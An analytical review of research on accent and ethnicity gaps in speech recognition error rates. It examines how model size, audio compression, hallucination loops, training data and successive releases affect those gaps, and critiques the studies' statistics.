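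The ethnicity results come from much larger groups. Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine models. The ratio of Black to white speakers' WER alone ranged from 1.1 to 1.8 with the Whisper models and from 1.3 to 3.7 with the LLM decoders. Four of the five LLM-based models also had a higher WER for Black speakers than Whisper large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues nonetheless conclude that LLM decoders do not widen racial gaps, because Granite Speech 8B had the lowest overall ethnicity ratio of any model except the inaccurate wav2vec 2.0.

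The exception is Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which had the lowest WER for Black speakers but still had a large relative gap between Black and white speakers. Its WER was 18% lower than Whisper large-v3's for Black speakers and 70% lower for white speakers.

Ginjala and colleagues recommend Granite Speech 8B where fairness between ethnic groups matters most. It does better than Qwen3-ASR 1.7B only on the ratio of the worst-served group's WER to the best-served group's. Its WER was higher for all seven groups, and its absolute gap between the best- and worst-served groups was larger, at 6.8 points against 5.7.

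Fair-Speech participants made up their own commands, so wording may differ between groups, although Ginjala and colleagues describe the dataset as the same sentences read by everyone. Comparisons by first language can also mislead. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for L1 English speakers and 3.8% for L1 Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the gap to the ethnic makeup of the L1 English group, which has a large share of Black and Native American speakers.

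### Whisper and Indian-accented English

The accent ratio of 5.34 for Whisper large-v3 comes from its WER for Indian speakers, which was higher than that of the smallest Whisper model:

| Model | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER for Indian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 12.9% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 17.6% |
| Whisper medium | 10.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 19.0% |

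Substitutions fell as the models grew, and large-v3 made the fewest. With the medium model's insertion rate (1.53%) instead of its own (9.62%), large-v3's WER would have fallen from 18.99% to 10.9%, the lowest of the three. Its accent ratio would have fallen to about 3.7, and African speakers would have been the worst-served group.

Ginjala and colleagues interpret the insertions as a tendency to hallucinate on Indian-accented speech. They sort the 495 insertions into 213 repetitions, 236 function words (such as "the" and "of") and 46 other words. In one example, large-v3 transcribed a sentence about an officer named Boyd as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over.

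That one recording could explain nearly all of the increase. Whisper's output limit in this study was 440 tokens per recording, and common words usually take one token each. A loop that ran to the limit would therefore replace a ten-word sentence with about 440 words, adding about 430 insertions. Large-v3 made only 416 more insertions than the medium model across all 511 Indian recordings. The types of words inserted are also consistent with this explanation. Half of the words in the loop are function words, so it would add about 215 insertions to each of the two large categories.

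The confidence interval supports this explanation. It is 9.5% to 43.5% for large-v3, but only 11.8% to 14.6% for the medium model. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given recording about 37% of the time and includes it four or more times about 2% of the time. If one recording had 430 insertions, the group's WER would be about 11% without it, 19% with one copy and 44% with four, which is close to the published result and its interval. Confirming this would require counts for each recording, but a few loops, or even one, are a more likely explanation than a general problem with Indian accents.

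Results from other recordings are consistent with this. On AppTek's customer-service calls, Whisper large-v3's WER for Indian speakers was the third lowest of 14 accent groups. Loops were also rare in *HALAS* (2026), which used recordings chosen to provoke hallucinations. On average, 1.1% of transcripts contained a loop, although between 21.4% and 43.8% contained some kind of hallucination, depending on the model.

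A loop is still a serious failure for the speaker whose sentence is lost. But a single loop can add more errors than hundreds of ordinary mistakes, so to show that loops happen more often with one accent, researchers would have to compare the share of recordings with loops in each accent group.

### Model size within each family

Model size had no consistent effect on accent ratios across the three model families. The larger Qwen3-ASR model had a lower accent ratio than the smaller one (1.82 versus 2.72) and a lower ethnicity ratio (3.03 versus 3.68). However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of LLM size, because the larger model also has a larger encoder. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists the encoders at 300 million and 180 million parameters.

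The two Granite models share an encoder, which makes them a better test of the decoder's effect. With the larger LLM, the ethnicity ratio fell from 2.53 to 2.28, but the accent ratio rose from 3.30 to 3.74. That rise depends on the 51 African recordings, where WER rose from 10.0% to 16.1%, an increase of only about 30 errors. The Indian/US ratio barely changed.

Across three Whisper models of increasing size, the ethnicity ratio fell from 4.04 to 3.28 to 3.13. The accent ratio rose only with large-v3, mostly because of insertion errors. Large-v3 also differs from the two smaller models in its training data and uses 128 frequency bands instead of 80.

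### Audio compression

An LLM decoder receives audio as a series of vectors, and more compression leaves fewer vectors for each second of speech. Ginjala and colleagues class Qwen3-ASR as low compression, Canary-Qwen as medium and Granite Speech as high. Granite uses a Q-former, a small module that summarises each short window of encoder output in a few vectors. Among the models with about two billion parameters, the accent ratio rises with compression, from 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR to 2.00 for Canary-Qwen and 3.30 for Granite. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that compression discards the fine phonetic detail needed to recognise accented speech, and conclude that encoder design matters more for fairness than LLM size.

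The evidence that audio compression increases accent errors is weak. The labels exaggerate the difference between Qwen3-ASR and Granite. Qwen3-ASR passes 12.5 vectors per second to its LLM and Granite passes 10, according to *Granite-speech* (2025). Whisper's encoder compresses audio the least over time, producing 50 vectors per second, yet Whisper large-v3 had the highest accent ratio.

Granite Speech 2B's high ratio is also partly due to its 3.1% WER on Canadian speakers, the lowest that any of the nine models achieved for any accent. The models do not rank in the same order on the two largest accent groups, where the Indian/US ratio is 1.35 for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, 1.23 for Canary-Qwen and 1.24 for Granite Speech 2B. On ethnicity, Granite has the lowest ratio of the three. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that patterns relevant to ethnicity survive compression better than those relevant to accent,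 but they do not test this. The three models also differ in training data, encoder and LLM, any of which could explain the results.

Experiments that vary compression within one model show that heavier compression can reduce accuracy. *Voxtral* (2025) compared 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 vectors per second. Recognition accuracy hardly changed down to 12.5, but at 6.25 the French WER rose by more than a point. *Impact of Frame Rates on Speech Tokenizer* (2025) tested a module that turns speech into discrete units. When its rate was reduced from 12.5 to 5 units per second, English WER rose from 3.5% to 8.5% and Mandarin character error rate rose from 6.9% to 27.2%. The Q-former itself does not seem to be the problem, since *Granite-speech* found it about as accurate as a simpler adapter at the same compression, or slightly better. None of these comparisons separates speakers by accent.

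Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, who wrote the nine-model study with a fourth researcher, later tested compression directly in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026). They fine-tuned Granite Speech 2B at five compression levels, from 16.8 down to 6.3 vectors per second, keeping the encoder, LLM and data the same. They repeated the training with up to six random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training examples.

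After fine-tuning on 460 hours of audiobooks, the random seed explained 91.0% of the variation in the accent gap, while compression explained 1.1%. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group WER, divided by the overall WER. For the ethnicity gap, the seed explained 85.3% and compression 8.3%, but compression mattered more than the seed for the age and gender gaps. With 960 hours of more varied audiobooks, the seed was no longer the dominant factor on most measures, but it still explained 70.7% of the variation in the accent gap.

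The training runs' WERs differed by only 0.04 points on standard audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice. The accent ratio closely tracked overall WER (a correlation of 0.94), so a run with a high ratio was usually worse at recognising Common Voice in general. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* estimates that, after the 460-hour training, the accent ratios of two single-run models would have to differ by more than 3.38 to exceed the variation between seeds. That threshold may be too strict for released models, which learn from far more data, but the original difference between Qwen3-ASR and Granite was only 1.48. The paper also reports that only 5 of the 36 pairwise accent comparisons in the earlier study were statistically significant, even before allowing for variation between seeds.

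Reducing an encoder's depth can widen the absolute error gap between accent groups while barely changing the relative gap. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, connected a Whisper encoder to an LLM, removed encoder layers two at a time and retrained the adapter after each cut. On Common Voice, removing 8 of 32 layers raised WER from 11.1% to 17.8% for US speakers and from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and South Asian speakers. The absolute gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, but the ratio hardly changed, from 1.42 to 1.39. They used one seed and did not vary the LLM's size, so the experiment cannot show whether the encoder or the LLM matters more.

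The two studies by Ginjala and colleagues support only the narrower claim that a larger LLM does not reliably reduce accent gaps. Nobody has shown that less audio compression reduces them.

### Masking, noise and silence

Ginjala and colleagues also ran every model on damaged versions of both datasets. They used four kinds of damage at three levels each, for a total of 12 conditions and 216 runs. They added background noise, added echo, blanked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the audio, or inserted silence lasting 25%, 50% or 75% of the recording's length.

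Masking, which blanks out parts of the audio, removes words for every group. If it adds 30 points to the WER of two groups that started at 4% and 8%, their WERs become 34% and 38%. The ratio between them falls from 2.0 to 1.1, but the gap is still 4 points. With 30% masking, the WER ratio between ethnic groups fell by between 21% and 64%, depending on the model.

The absolute gap in WER between groups can grow while the ratio falls. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight encoder layers, WER on Fair-Speech rose from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers and from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers. The ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92, but the gap grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. Removing only two layers raised the ratio. It lowered overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but increased WER for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%.

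Masking also caused models to repeat words in loops. On Fair-Speech with 30% masking, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them repetitions, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B inserted 1,353, 3% of them repetitions. About half of Granite's insertions were repetitions, and Ginjala and colleagues again attribute this to compression. Training may also contribute to the differences, since the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to make transcription more stable and trained its model to output nothing when it detects no speech. The output limits also differed, at 440 tokens for Whisper and 256 for the LLM-based models, so each Whisper loop could run longer.

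Inserted silence removes no words, so it should leave most transcripts unchanged, and it barely affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen. Whisper, however, sometimes writes text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which large-v3 did so for 40.3% of recordings without speech. According to *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), the risk depends on where the non-speech sound falls and how long it lasts, and changing Whisper's settings helps only a little. In *Back to Basics*, short bursts of noise between stretches of speech raised the average WER of seven systems from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversations, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% on read sentences.

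If silence triggers a loop in one group's recordings but not in the others', the ratio between groups jumps. The largest increase in the nine-model study was for Whisper small, whose accent ratio rose from 3.23 to 15.0 with 25% silence. WER for African speakers more than quadrupled, to about 85%. Their 51 recordings contain only about 500 words, so the increase amounts to roughly 330 errors, fewer than a single full-length loop can produce. With 50% or 75% silence, the ratio returned almost to its original level, which suggests that silence doesn't make African accents harder to recognise in general.

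Whisper large-v3 shows the same instability. With 75% silence, its WER for Indian speakers fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, while for speakers from England it rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. About two full-length loops would be enough to explain the rise. Ginjala and colleagues describe this as silence redistributing bias between accents, but the changes could reflect which recordings happened to loop.

Moderate noise provides better evidence that damaged audio can widen an accent gap. With speech 10 decibels louder than the noise, the accent ratio of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B rose from 1.82 to 2.96. Part of that rise came from Canadian speakers, whose WER fell from 4.6% to 3.9%, a difference of about seven words. But the gap between the two largest groups, US and Indian speakers, also widened. WER rose from 5.8% to 7.4% for US speakers and from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers, which nearly doubled the absolute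 gap and raised the ratio from 1.35 to 1.53. A likely reason is that noise blurs the differences between sounds for everyone, and when a speaker's vowels already lie between two of the recogniser's categories, less blurring is enough to cause an error.

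## Whether larger models and newer systems narrow the gap

Errors fall for nearly everyone as models and training collections grow, but the gap between accents can grow, shrink or stay the same. Many developers expect it to shrink, partly because larger collections contain more speech in each accent. If one recording in a thousand has a particular accent, 1,000 hours of training data contain about one hour of it, while the 680,000 hours used to train the first Whisper models contain about 680. A larger model also has more capacity to learn several pronunciations of the same word.

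Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, describe the effect of scale with a power law:

WER = β × x^(−α)

Here x is a measure of scale, such as the number of parameters, β sets the overall level of error, and α sets how quickly errors fall. Each doubling of x removes the same share of the remaining errors. With an α of 0.25, one doubling removes 16% and four remove half. If two accents with WERs of 20% and 10% both had this α, four doublings would bring them to 10% and 5%. The absolute gap would halve, but the ratio would still be 2. The ratio falls only if α is larger for the accent with the higher WER.

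Newer models tend to be larger and trained on more hours of data, but not always, and discussions of scale often fail to separate model size, training data and release date. Qwen3-ASR 0.6B is much newer than Whisper large-v2 and has less than half as many parameters, yet its average WER on AppTek's customer-service calls was 9.2%, compared with 16.0% for Whisper large-v2.

### Model size

Chen and colleagues trained seven models, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, with the same settings and the same 180,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. Average WER on six English test sets fell from 12.1% with the smallest model to 6.3% with the 9-billion-parameter model. On the 50 languages with the least training data (under 35 hours each), it fell from 59% with the 1-billion-parameter model to 45% with the 9-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models can reduce bias.

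The absolute gap between these languages and the best-served ones must have narrowed, because a language with a WER below 14% cannot improve by 14 points. The ratio of their WERs fell only if the best-served languages improved by less than 24%. Larger models barely improved translation from Japanese into English, because the training data contained only one hour of it. These results compare separate languages and may not carry over to accents that share a vocabulary and a spelling system.

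For English, three sources allow comparisons within a model family. Roll and Graham tested several sizes of Whisper on L1 and L2 speakers, Veliche and colleagues tested two sizes on Fair-Speech in 2024, and Beck and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen3-ASR and Granite models on the AppTek calls.

| Models | Groups compared | WERs, smaller model | WERs, larger model | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
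| Whisper tiny and medium | L2 / L1 speakers, Speech Accent Archive | 11.9% / 3.6% | 4.6% / 1.0% | 8.3 → 3.6 points | 3.31 → 4.60 |
| Whisper small and large-v2 | Black / white speakers, Fair-Speech | 17.0% / 4.5% | 9.5% / 4.0% | 12.5 → 5.6 points | 3.77 → 2.40 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B and 1.7B | Worst / best of 14 accents, AppTek | 12.4% / 5.3% | 11.1% / 4.7% | 7.1 → 6.4 points | 2.34 → 2.36 |
| Granite 2B and 8B | Worst / best of 14 accents, AppTek | 19.1% / 6.4% | 18.8% / 6.2% | 12.7 → 12.6 points | 2.98 → 3.03 |

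The absolute gap narrowed in every comparison, although for Granite the change was negligible. The ratio rose in one comparison, fell in another and hardly changed in the two from AppTek, where the larger model had a lower WER for all 14 accents. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models and also found no consistent effect of size on accent ratios.

Roll and Graham report that Whisper's WER was 244% higher for L2 speakers than for L1 speakers with the tiny model, and 504% higher with the medium one. But those percentages compare different kinds of material. The L1 recordings are mostly careful readings, while the L2 recordings include English exams and exercises from an online practice site. In the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same 69 words, the tiny model got about 2.5 words wrong for the average L1 speaker and 8 for the average L2 speaker. The medium model got about 0.7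 and 3 wrong. Errors therefore fell by more words for L2 speakers but by a larger percentage for L1 speakers.

On Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues calculate the relative gap between groups by dividing the difference in WER by the higher WER. From Whisper small to large-v2, this gap fell from 73% to 61% between ethnic groups, from 61% to 51% between men and women, from 60% to 51% between age groups and from 49% to 43% between income groups. It also fell between L1 and L2 speakers, from 41% to 38%. The 38% is calculated from the paper's WERs for large-v2, which were higher for L1 speakers (6.11%) than for L2 speakers (3.78%). The paper itself reports an increase to 47% and describes first language as an exception.

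Scores from separate studies can't be directly compared to track progress, even when the recordings are the same. When Ginjala and colleagues tested Whisper small on Fair-Speech, they got a WER for Black speakers (18.6%) similar to the 2024 study's, but their ratio between Black and white speakers was at most 1.8, compared with 3.8 in 2024. That implies a WER of at least 10% for white speakers, more than twice the 2024 figure. The model and dataset were the same, so the settings or scoring must have differed. Comparing the 2024 scores with the later study's scores for a newer model could make that difference look like a change in fairness.

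Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined how model size affects the recognition of particular features of speech. They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers in CORAAL and compared utterances with and without two features. One was a pronunciation feature, the simplified consonant group in "tes'" for "test", and the other was a grammatical feature, the missing verb in "she happy". The missing verb raised the WER of the whole utterance more, while the simplified consonants mainly worsened recognition of the word they occurred in.

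Larger or better-trained versions of a model had a lower overall word error rate, but the effects of the two features did not consistently shrink. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better handling of noise, rare words and fast speech, which helps every speaker. Because one of the features is grammatical, this is evidence about dialect as much as accent.

### Hours of training data

For English, adding more data of the same kind soon brings little improvement. When Radford and colleagues increased Whisper's training data from 54,000 to 680,000 hours, the average English WER fell by only one point. They suggest that the model may have been approaching human accuracy. That explanation is more plausible for accents the model already transcribes well than for accents with high error rates. An average over English test sets also cannot show whether the accents with high error rates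 were still improving.

Chen and colleagues tested the effects of both the quantity and the variety of training data. They trained models of one billion parameters on random samples of their collection, from 11,250 hours up to the full 180,000, so that the mixture of sources stayed the same. Performance improved in most languages, but it soon levelled off in many and got worse in a few. When the researchers added 180,000 hours from a new source, performance improved markedly in several languages where it had levelled off, including Korean, Polish and Dutch. They conclude that adding data soon stops helping unless the data also becomes more diverse. By the same reasoning, another 100,000 hours of mostly American speech would do little for speakers of Nigerian English, but the experiment did not separate accents.

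The result most favourable to using more data comes from two Meta models that Veliche and colleagues trained on social media video. They used 29,800 hours with human transcripts for the first model and more than two million hours, most of which larger models had transcribed, for the second.

| Group in Fair-Speech | WER, 29,800 hours | WER, over 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 14.2% | 4.9% |
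| White speakers | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| L1 speakers | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| L2 speakers | 7.5% | 4.7% |

Black speakers' errors fell by 66% and white speakers' by 36%, so both the absolute gap and the ratio narrowed. The difference by first language almost disappeared. Only the relative gap between income groups widened, from 31% to 38%.

The second model was also larger, with about 290 million parameters compared with about 50 million in the first, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. The narrow gap in the table also depends on pooling all speakers' words. After the regression that accounts for differences between individual speakers, the second model still made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Veliche and colleagues did not publish the same regression for the first model, so readers cannot tell how much the adjusted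 gap changed.

Training on a smaller, better-matched collection of speech can give similar accuracy to training on a much larger general one without making the system fairer. Zhang and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser on about 690 hours of transcribed speech from the Netherlands and Flanders, using representations from an encoder pretrained on 53 languages. It performed about as well as Whisper large-v2, which was trained on 680,000 hours of mostly English speech, and the gaps between groups of speakers followed much the same pattern in both systems.

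### A scaling law for Jamaican Patois

In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on three amounts of Jamaican Patois music to measure the trade-off between model size and data for speakers whom recognisers serve very badly. Jamaican Patois, or Jamaican Creole, is a language with its own grammar that grew out of contact between English and other languages, rather than an accent of English. The recordings are also songs, with instruments in the background.

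| Training data | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 hours | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

They fitted a power law to these twelve WERs:

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

M is the number of parameters, D is the hours of training data, and the resulting WER is a fraction, so 0.30 means 30%. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies WER by 2^(−0.255), or 0.838, which removes about 16% of the errors. Doubling the training data multiplies it by 2^(−0.269), or 0.830, which removes about 17%.

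*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites the law as evidence that data brings greater gains than model size for underrepresented varieties, and therefore as a reason to use Whisper medium instead of large. A difference of one percentage point per doubling hardly supports that choice. According to the law, moving to the large model, which is about twice the size, would help nearly as much as transcribing another 40 hours of music. There may still be good reasons to prefer the medium model, such as the need to run it on small computers.

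The law is also less certain than its three-digit exponents imply, because the data exponent rests on a single doubling, from 20 hours to 40. That doubling cut errors by 11% for the tiny model, 16% for the base, 20% for the small and 25% for the medium. Larger models seem to have benefited more from the extra songs, whereas the formula assumes the same benefit at every size. If the formula held, the medium model would need more than 30,000 hours of transcribed Patois to reach a WER of 5%, about what Whisper large achieves on standard English. That extrapolation is too long to plan around, but it suggests that a few more hours of data would reduce errors only slightly.

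Model size did not make up for a lack of relevant training data. Whisper large, which Madden and colleagues did not fine-tune, had the highest WER, at 89%, while the tiny model reached 70% after 40 hours of training on Patois. Part of that difference probably comes from spelling, since fine-tuning also teaches a model how the transcribers write Patois. Madden and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned models performed for English speakers, so their results show improvement for Patois speakers but not whether the gap between the two groups narrowed.

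### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

In a longitudinal study, Metzger and colleagues tested whether newer systems serve minority accents better. They compared 16 systems, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025). The others were Microsoft's WavLM, three versions of Whisper, Meta's MMS and SeamlessM4T, four versions of OWSM (a public reconstruction of Whisper from Carnegie Mellon University), two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Google's Chirp 3.

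The recordings came from the Speech Accent Archive, OpenSLR83, L2-ARCTIC and ALLSSTAR. The researchers treated the read and unscripted parts of L2-ARCTIC as two datasets and the four kinds of reading in ALLSSTAR as four, which made eight datasets. In each dataset, they subtracted the WER of a standard accent from that of the accent with the highest average WER. The standard was mainstream US English, except in OpenSLR83, where it was Southern British English.

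Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers in OpenSLR83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*. Metzger and colleagues correlated the gap with the systems' order of release and found a statistically significant decline in only two datasets, OpenSLR83 (a correlation of −0.75) and the read part of L2-ARCTIC (−0.60). The system that did best on Vietnamese speakers in L2-ARCTIC still had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and with Omnilingual it was back at its average for the whole period.

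These gaps are absolute, so they avoid the usual objection to ratios, which can grow even while everyone benefits. But the absence of a significant decline in six datasets is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 16 systems, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant, so a moderate downward trend would go undetected. The six datasets are also not independent, since four of them come from the same ALLSSTAR speakers. The unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC is very small and has only one US speaker for comparison.

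### Mean degradation

Metzger and colleagues also asked how much speakers lose when a newer system turns out to be worse. They compare every system with every earlier one, keep only the pairs in which the newer system has the higher WER, and average the increases:

Mean degradation = average of [WER(newer) − WER(older)], over pairs where this is above zero

Suppose four systems, in order of release, have WERs of 20%, 12%, 18% and 10% for some accent. Of the six pairs of earlier and later systems, only one shows an increase in WER, from 12% to 18%, so the mean degradation is 6 points. The measure excludes all improvements, including the halving of WER from the first system to the last.

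| Dataset | Accent with the highest WER | Its mean degradation | Standard accent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, human rights text | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
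| ALLSSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The minority accent always had the larger figure, and the difference was significant in every dataset except OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. The two figures are almost equal in the archive because the first version of Whisper did unusually badly on US speakers.

A higher mean degradation is partly to be expected when WER is higher. If the imaginary systems had WERs of 10%, 6%, 9% and 5% for a standard accent, half those for the other accent, the standard accent's mean degradation would be 3 points instead of 6, even though both groups' WERs had risen and fallen by the same proportions. The extra points still matter, because six more errors per hundred words are worse for users than three. But the measure cannot show that developers' choices harm minority accents more than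 those accents' higher error rates already imply.

The biggest losses came with MMS. For Nkore speakers, its WER was 65 points higher than that of Whisper large-v2 on one list of short sentences and 45 points higher on the other, although Whisper large-v2 was released five months earlier. When a Korean speaker read "Please call Stella. Ask her to bring these things", MMS transcribed it as "please costella escr to bring these things". Meta had built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its output seems to spell out the sounds without matching them to English words.

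### What the order of release can and cannot show

The main difficulty with the timeline is that its systems were built for different purposes. MMS was not released as a successor to Whisper for English, OWSM was meant to reproduce Whisper with public data, and Qwen-Audio handles many tasks besides transcription. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge these differences but defend the comparison because they want to describe how the field as a whole treats minority accents, not to compare training methods, and because the field routinely ranks different kinds of systems by a single WER.

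The timeline shows that a recent release date does not guarantee better recognition of a minority accent. It does not support claims about scale, because size, data, purpose and design all change from one system to the next. It is also weak evidence of how good the best available system was at each date, since someone dictating in English could have ignored MMS and kept using Whisper.

Canary-Qwen was designed for accurate English transcription and had a WER of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard. But for Nkore speakers it did worse than Whisper models from 2022, by 6.7 points on one ALLSSTAR list and 10.1 points on *The Little Prince*. For example, it transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty".

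Using the worst of up to 22 small groups as the comparison accent overstates the average gap, because some groups score badly partly by chance. It may also hide progress, because an accent that systems learned to recognise well after 2022 would have a lower average over the whole period and so be less likely to be chosen. The gaps describe the accents that stayed hardest, and a typical minority accent may have fared better.

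Another result from Metzger and colleagues avoids this problem. They ranked all the accents in each dataset by mean degradation, and mainstream US English had one of the three smallest figures in all seven datasets that include it. The chosen minority accents ranked less consistently. For *The Little Prince*, Vietnamese speakers had the seventh smallest degradation of 22, so most other accents degraded more. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that recognition of US English stayed stable than that recognition of any other particular accent worsened.

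Accent gaps can also differ more between systems available at about the same time than between successive generations. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) compared recent recognisers for financial voice assistants on Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British speakers. The difference between the highest and lowest group WER was 1.6 points with a model from Cohere and 9.4 points with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B when it received the audio in chunks. In that mode, Qwen3-ASR's WER for Scottish speakers was 22.2%. On the AppTek calls, the same model's WERs for Scottish and British speakers were only 1.9 points apart, so how an assistant delivers audio to the model may matter as much as the model's age.

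### Why setbacks go unnoticed

Metzger and colleagues attribute the persistence of the gap to developers' choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations they counted considered accent diversity. Every report tested mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as audiobooks and phone calls. Developers who also tested other accents usually did so in a narrower range of situations, such as the short read sentences of Common Voice.

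The researchers compare benchmarks to regression tests, which programmers run to check that a change has not broken existing features. Developers of a system with a new purpose accept some loss of accuracy on English, but they want to know how much. The reports on MMS and OWSM, for instance, state that Whisper does better on some standard benchmarks. If the WER on audiobooks had jumped by 45 points, the developers would have noticed and probably fixed it before release, but a jump of that size for Nkore speakers did not show up in any test they ran.

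This plausibly explains why large setbacks survive until release, but not why recognisers make more errors on these accents, which has more to do with the speech they are trained on. The evidence is circumstantial. MMS and Omnilingual, which had the largest setbacks, had no accent-focused evaluations, but both were built for more than a thousand languages, and that alone could explain their weak results in English. Three of Canary-Qwen's nine evaluations focused on accents, one of the highest shares, yet it still did worse than older models on Nkore speakers. A few accented test sets evidently do not prevent setbacks on accents they leave out. Better evidence would come from developers who added accent tests to their release checks and then compared how often later versions regressed.

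### Updates to the same product

The fairest way to test a newer version of a recogniser is to run the same recordings through both the old and new versions. Zhang and colleagues did this almost by accident in their study of Dutch, testing Microsoft's commercial recogniser in June 2024 and again in July 2025. The recordings covered native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native children and adults. Each group read aloud and talked to a machine, in the Netherlands and in Flanders, which gave 20 combinations of speaker group, speaking style and region.

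After a year of updates, the system's Dutch setting had a higher WER in 19 of the 20, all except non-native adults in Flanders talking to a machine. The Flemish setting hardly changed. Gaps by age, gender and regional accent stayed nearly the same with both settings.

With the Dutch setting, the gap between non-native adults and native teenagers shrank in three of the four kinds of recording. But in two of those three, both groups had more errors than before, and the gap narrowed only because the teenagers lost more accuracy. Reporting only the gap would make these two results look like improvements.

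Newer versions sometimes help. In June 2024, Zhang and colleagues also tested an older generation of Google's recogniser and found it substantially worse than the two Google systems in their final comparison. One of those two, Chirp 2, had the lowest overall WER on their Dutch and Flemish recordings. Customers of a commercial service often cannot choose which version they get, and the company may change it without reporting the effect on any group's error rate. To find out, customers would have to keep a set of recordings from their own users and retest the service on them after each update.

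## Reducing the gap through training data

Developers who want to narrow an accent gap can rarely afford all the recordings they want. A developer with money for 15 hours of transcribed speech could record 15 people for an hour each or 90 people for ten minutes each, and the speakers could share one accent or have several. Scaling laws such as the one for Jamaican Patois depend only on the total hours, so they do not help with these choices.

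### More hours, more speakers or more accents

In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of speakers, the minutes per speaker and the number of accents. They fine-tuned a pretrained MMS model with 300 million parameters on a few hours of speech, then tested it on accents absent from that speech.

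| Language | Main training accent | Accents added in the variety test | Test accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | American | Irish, British, Canadian, New Zealand | Six groups of L2 speakers |
| Spanish | Mexican | Four other Latin American regions | Four regions of Spain |
| Mandarin | Anhui | Ningxia, Shanghai, Guangxi, Guangdong | Seven other regions of China |

The study reports character error rate (CER), which closely tracked word error rate (WER) in its results. The first experiment increased the number of speakers while keeping the total amount of speech the same, so each speaker contributed less.

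| Training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Adding speakers helped in all three languages, although most of the English gain came from going from five speakers to ten. With at least five hours of Mandarin, adding speakers lowered the CER only from 23.1% to 21.3%. The larger Mandarin improvement was in models with a CER of 40% to 60%, which had barely learned to transcribe.

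Longer recordings from each person also helped, as long as there were several people. When Yong and colleagues trained on a single American speaker and increased the data to 40 hours, the CER kept falling for other Americans but stayed at about 20% for L2 speakers, so the gap widened. This is probably because one person's recordings, however long, contain only a narrow range of pronunciations for each vowel.

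Yong and colleagues tested accent variety by holding the training set at 20 English speakers, with an hour of speech each, and replacing Americans one at a time with speakers of other accents, up to four. The character error rate on L2 speakers fell slightly at first and then rose. Spanish followed the same pattern, and Mandarin showed no benefit. They conclude that recruiting more speakers matters more than seeking out different accents.

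That conclusion applies to a narrow case. At least 16 of the 20 English speakers were always American, which the researchers chose because public English datasets are similarly skewed. The added speakers were all L1, while the test speakers were all L2. An hour of Irish English, for example, contains little information about how Vietnamese speakers pronounce English. The experiment cannot show what would happen with ten Indian and ten Korean speakers. Its English test set also has only one speaker per accent.

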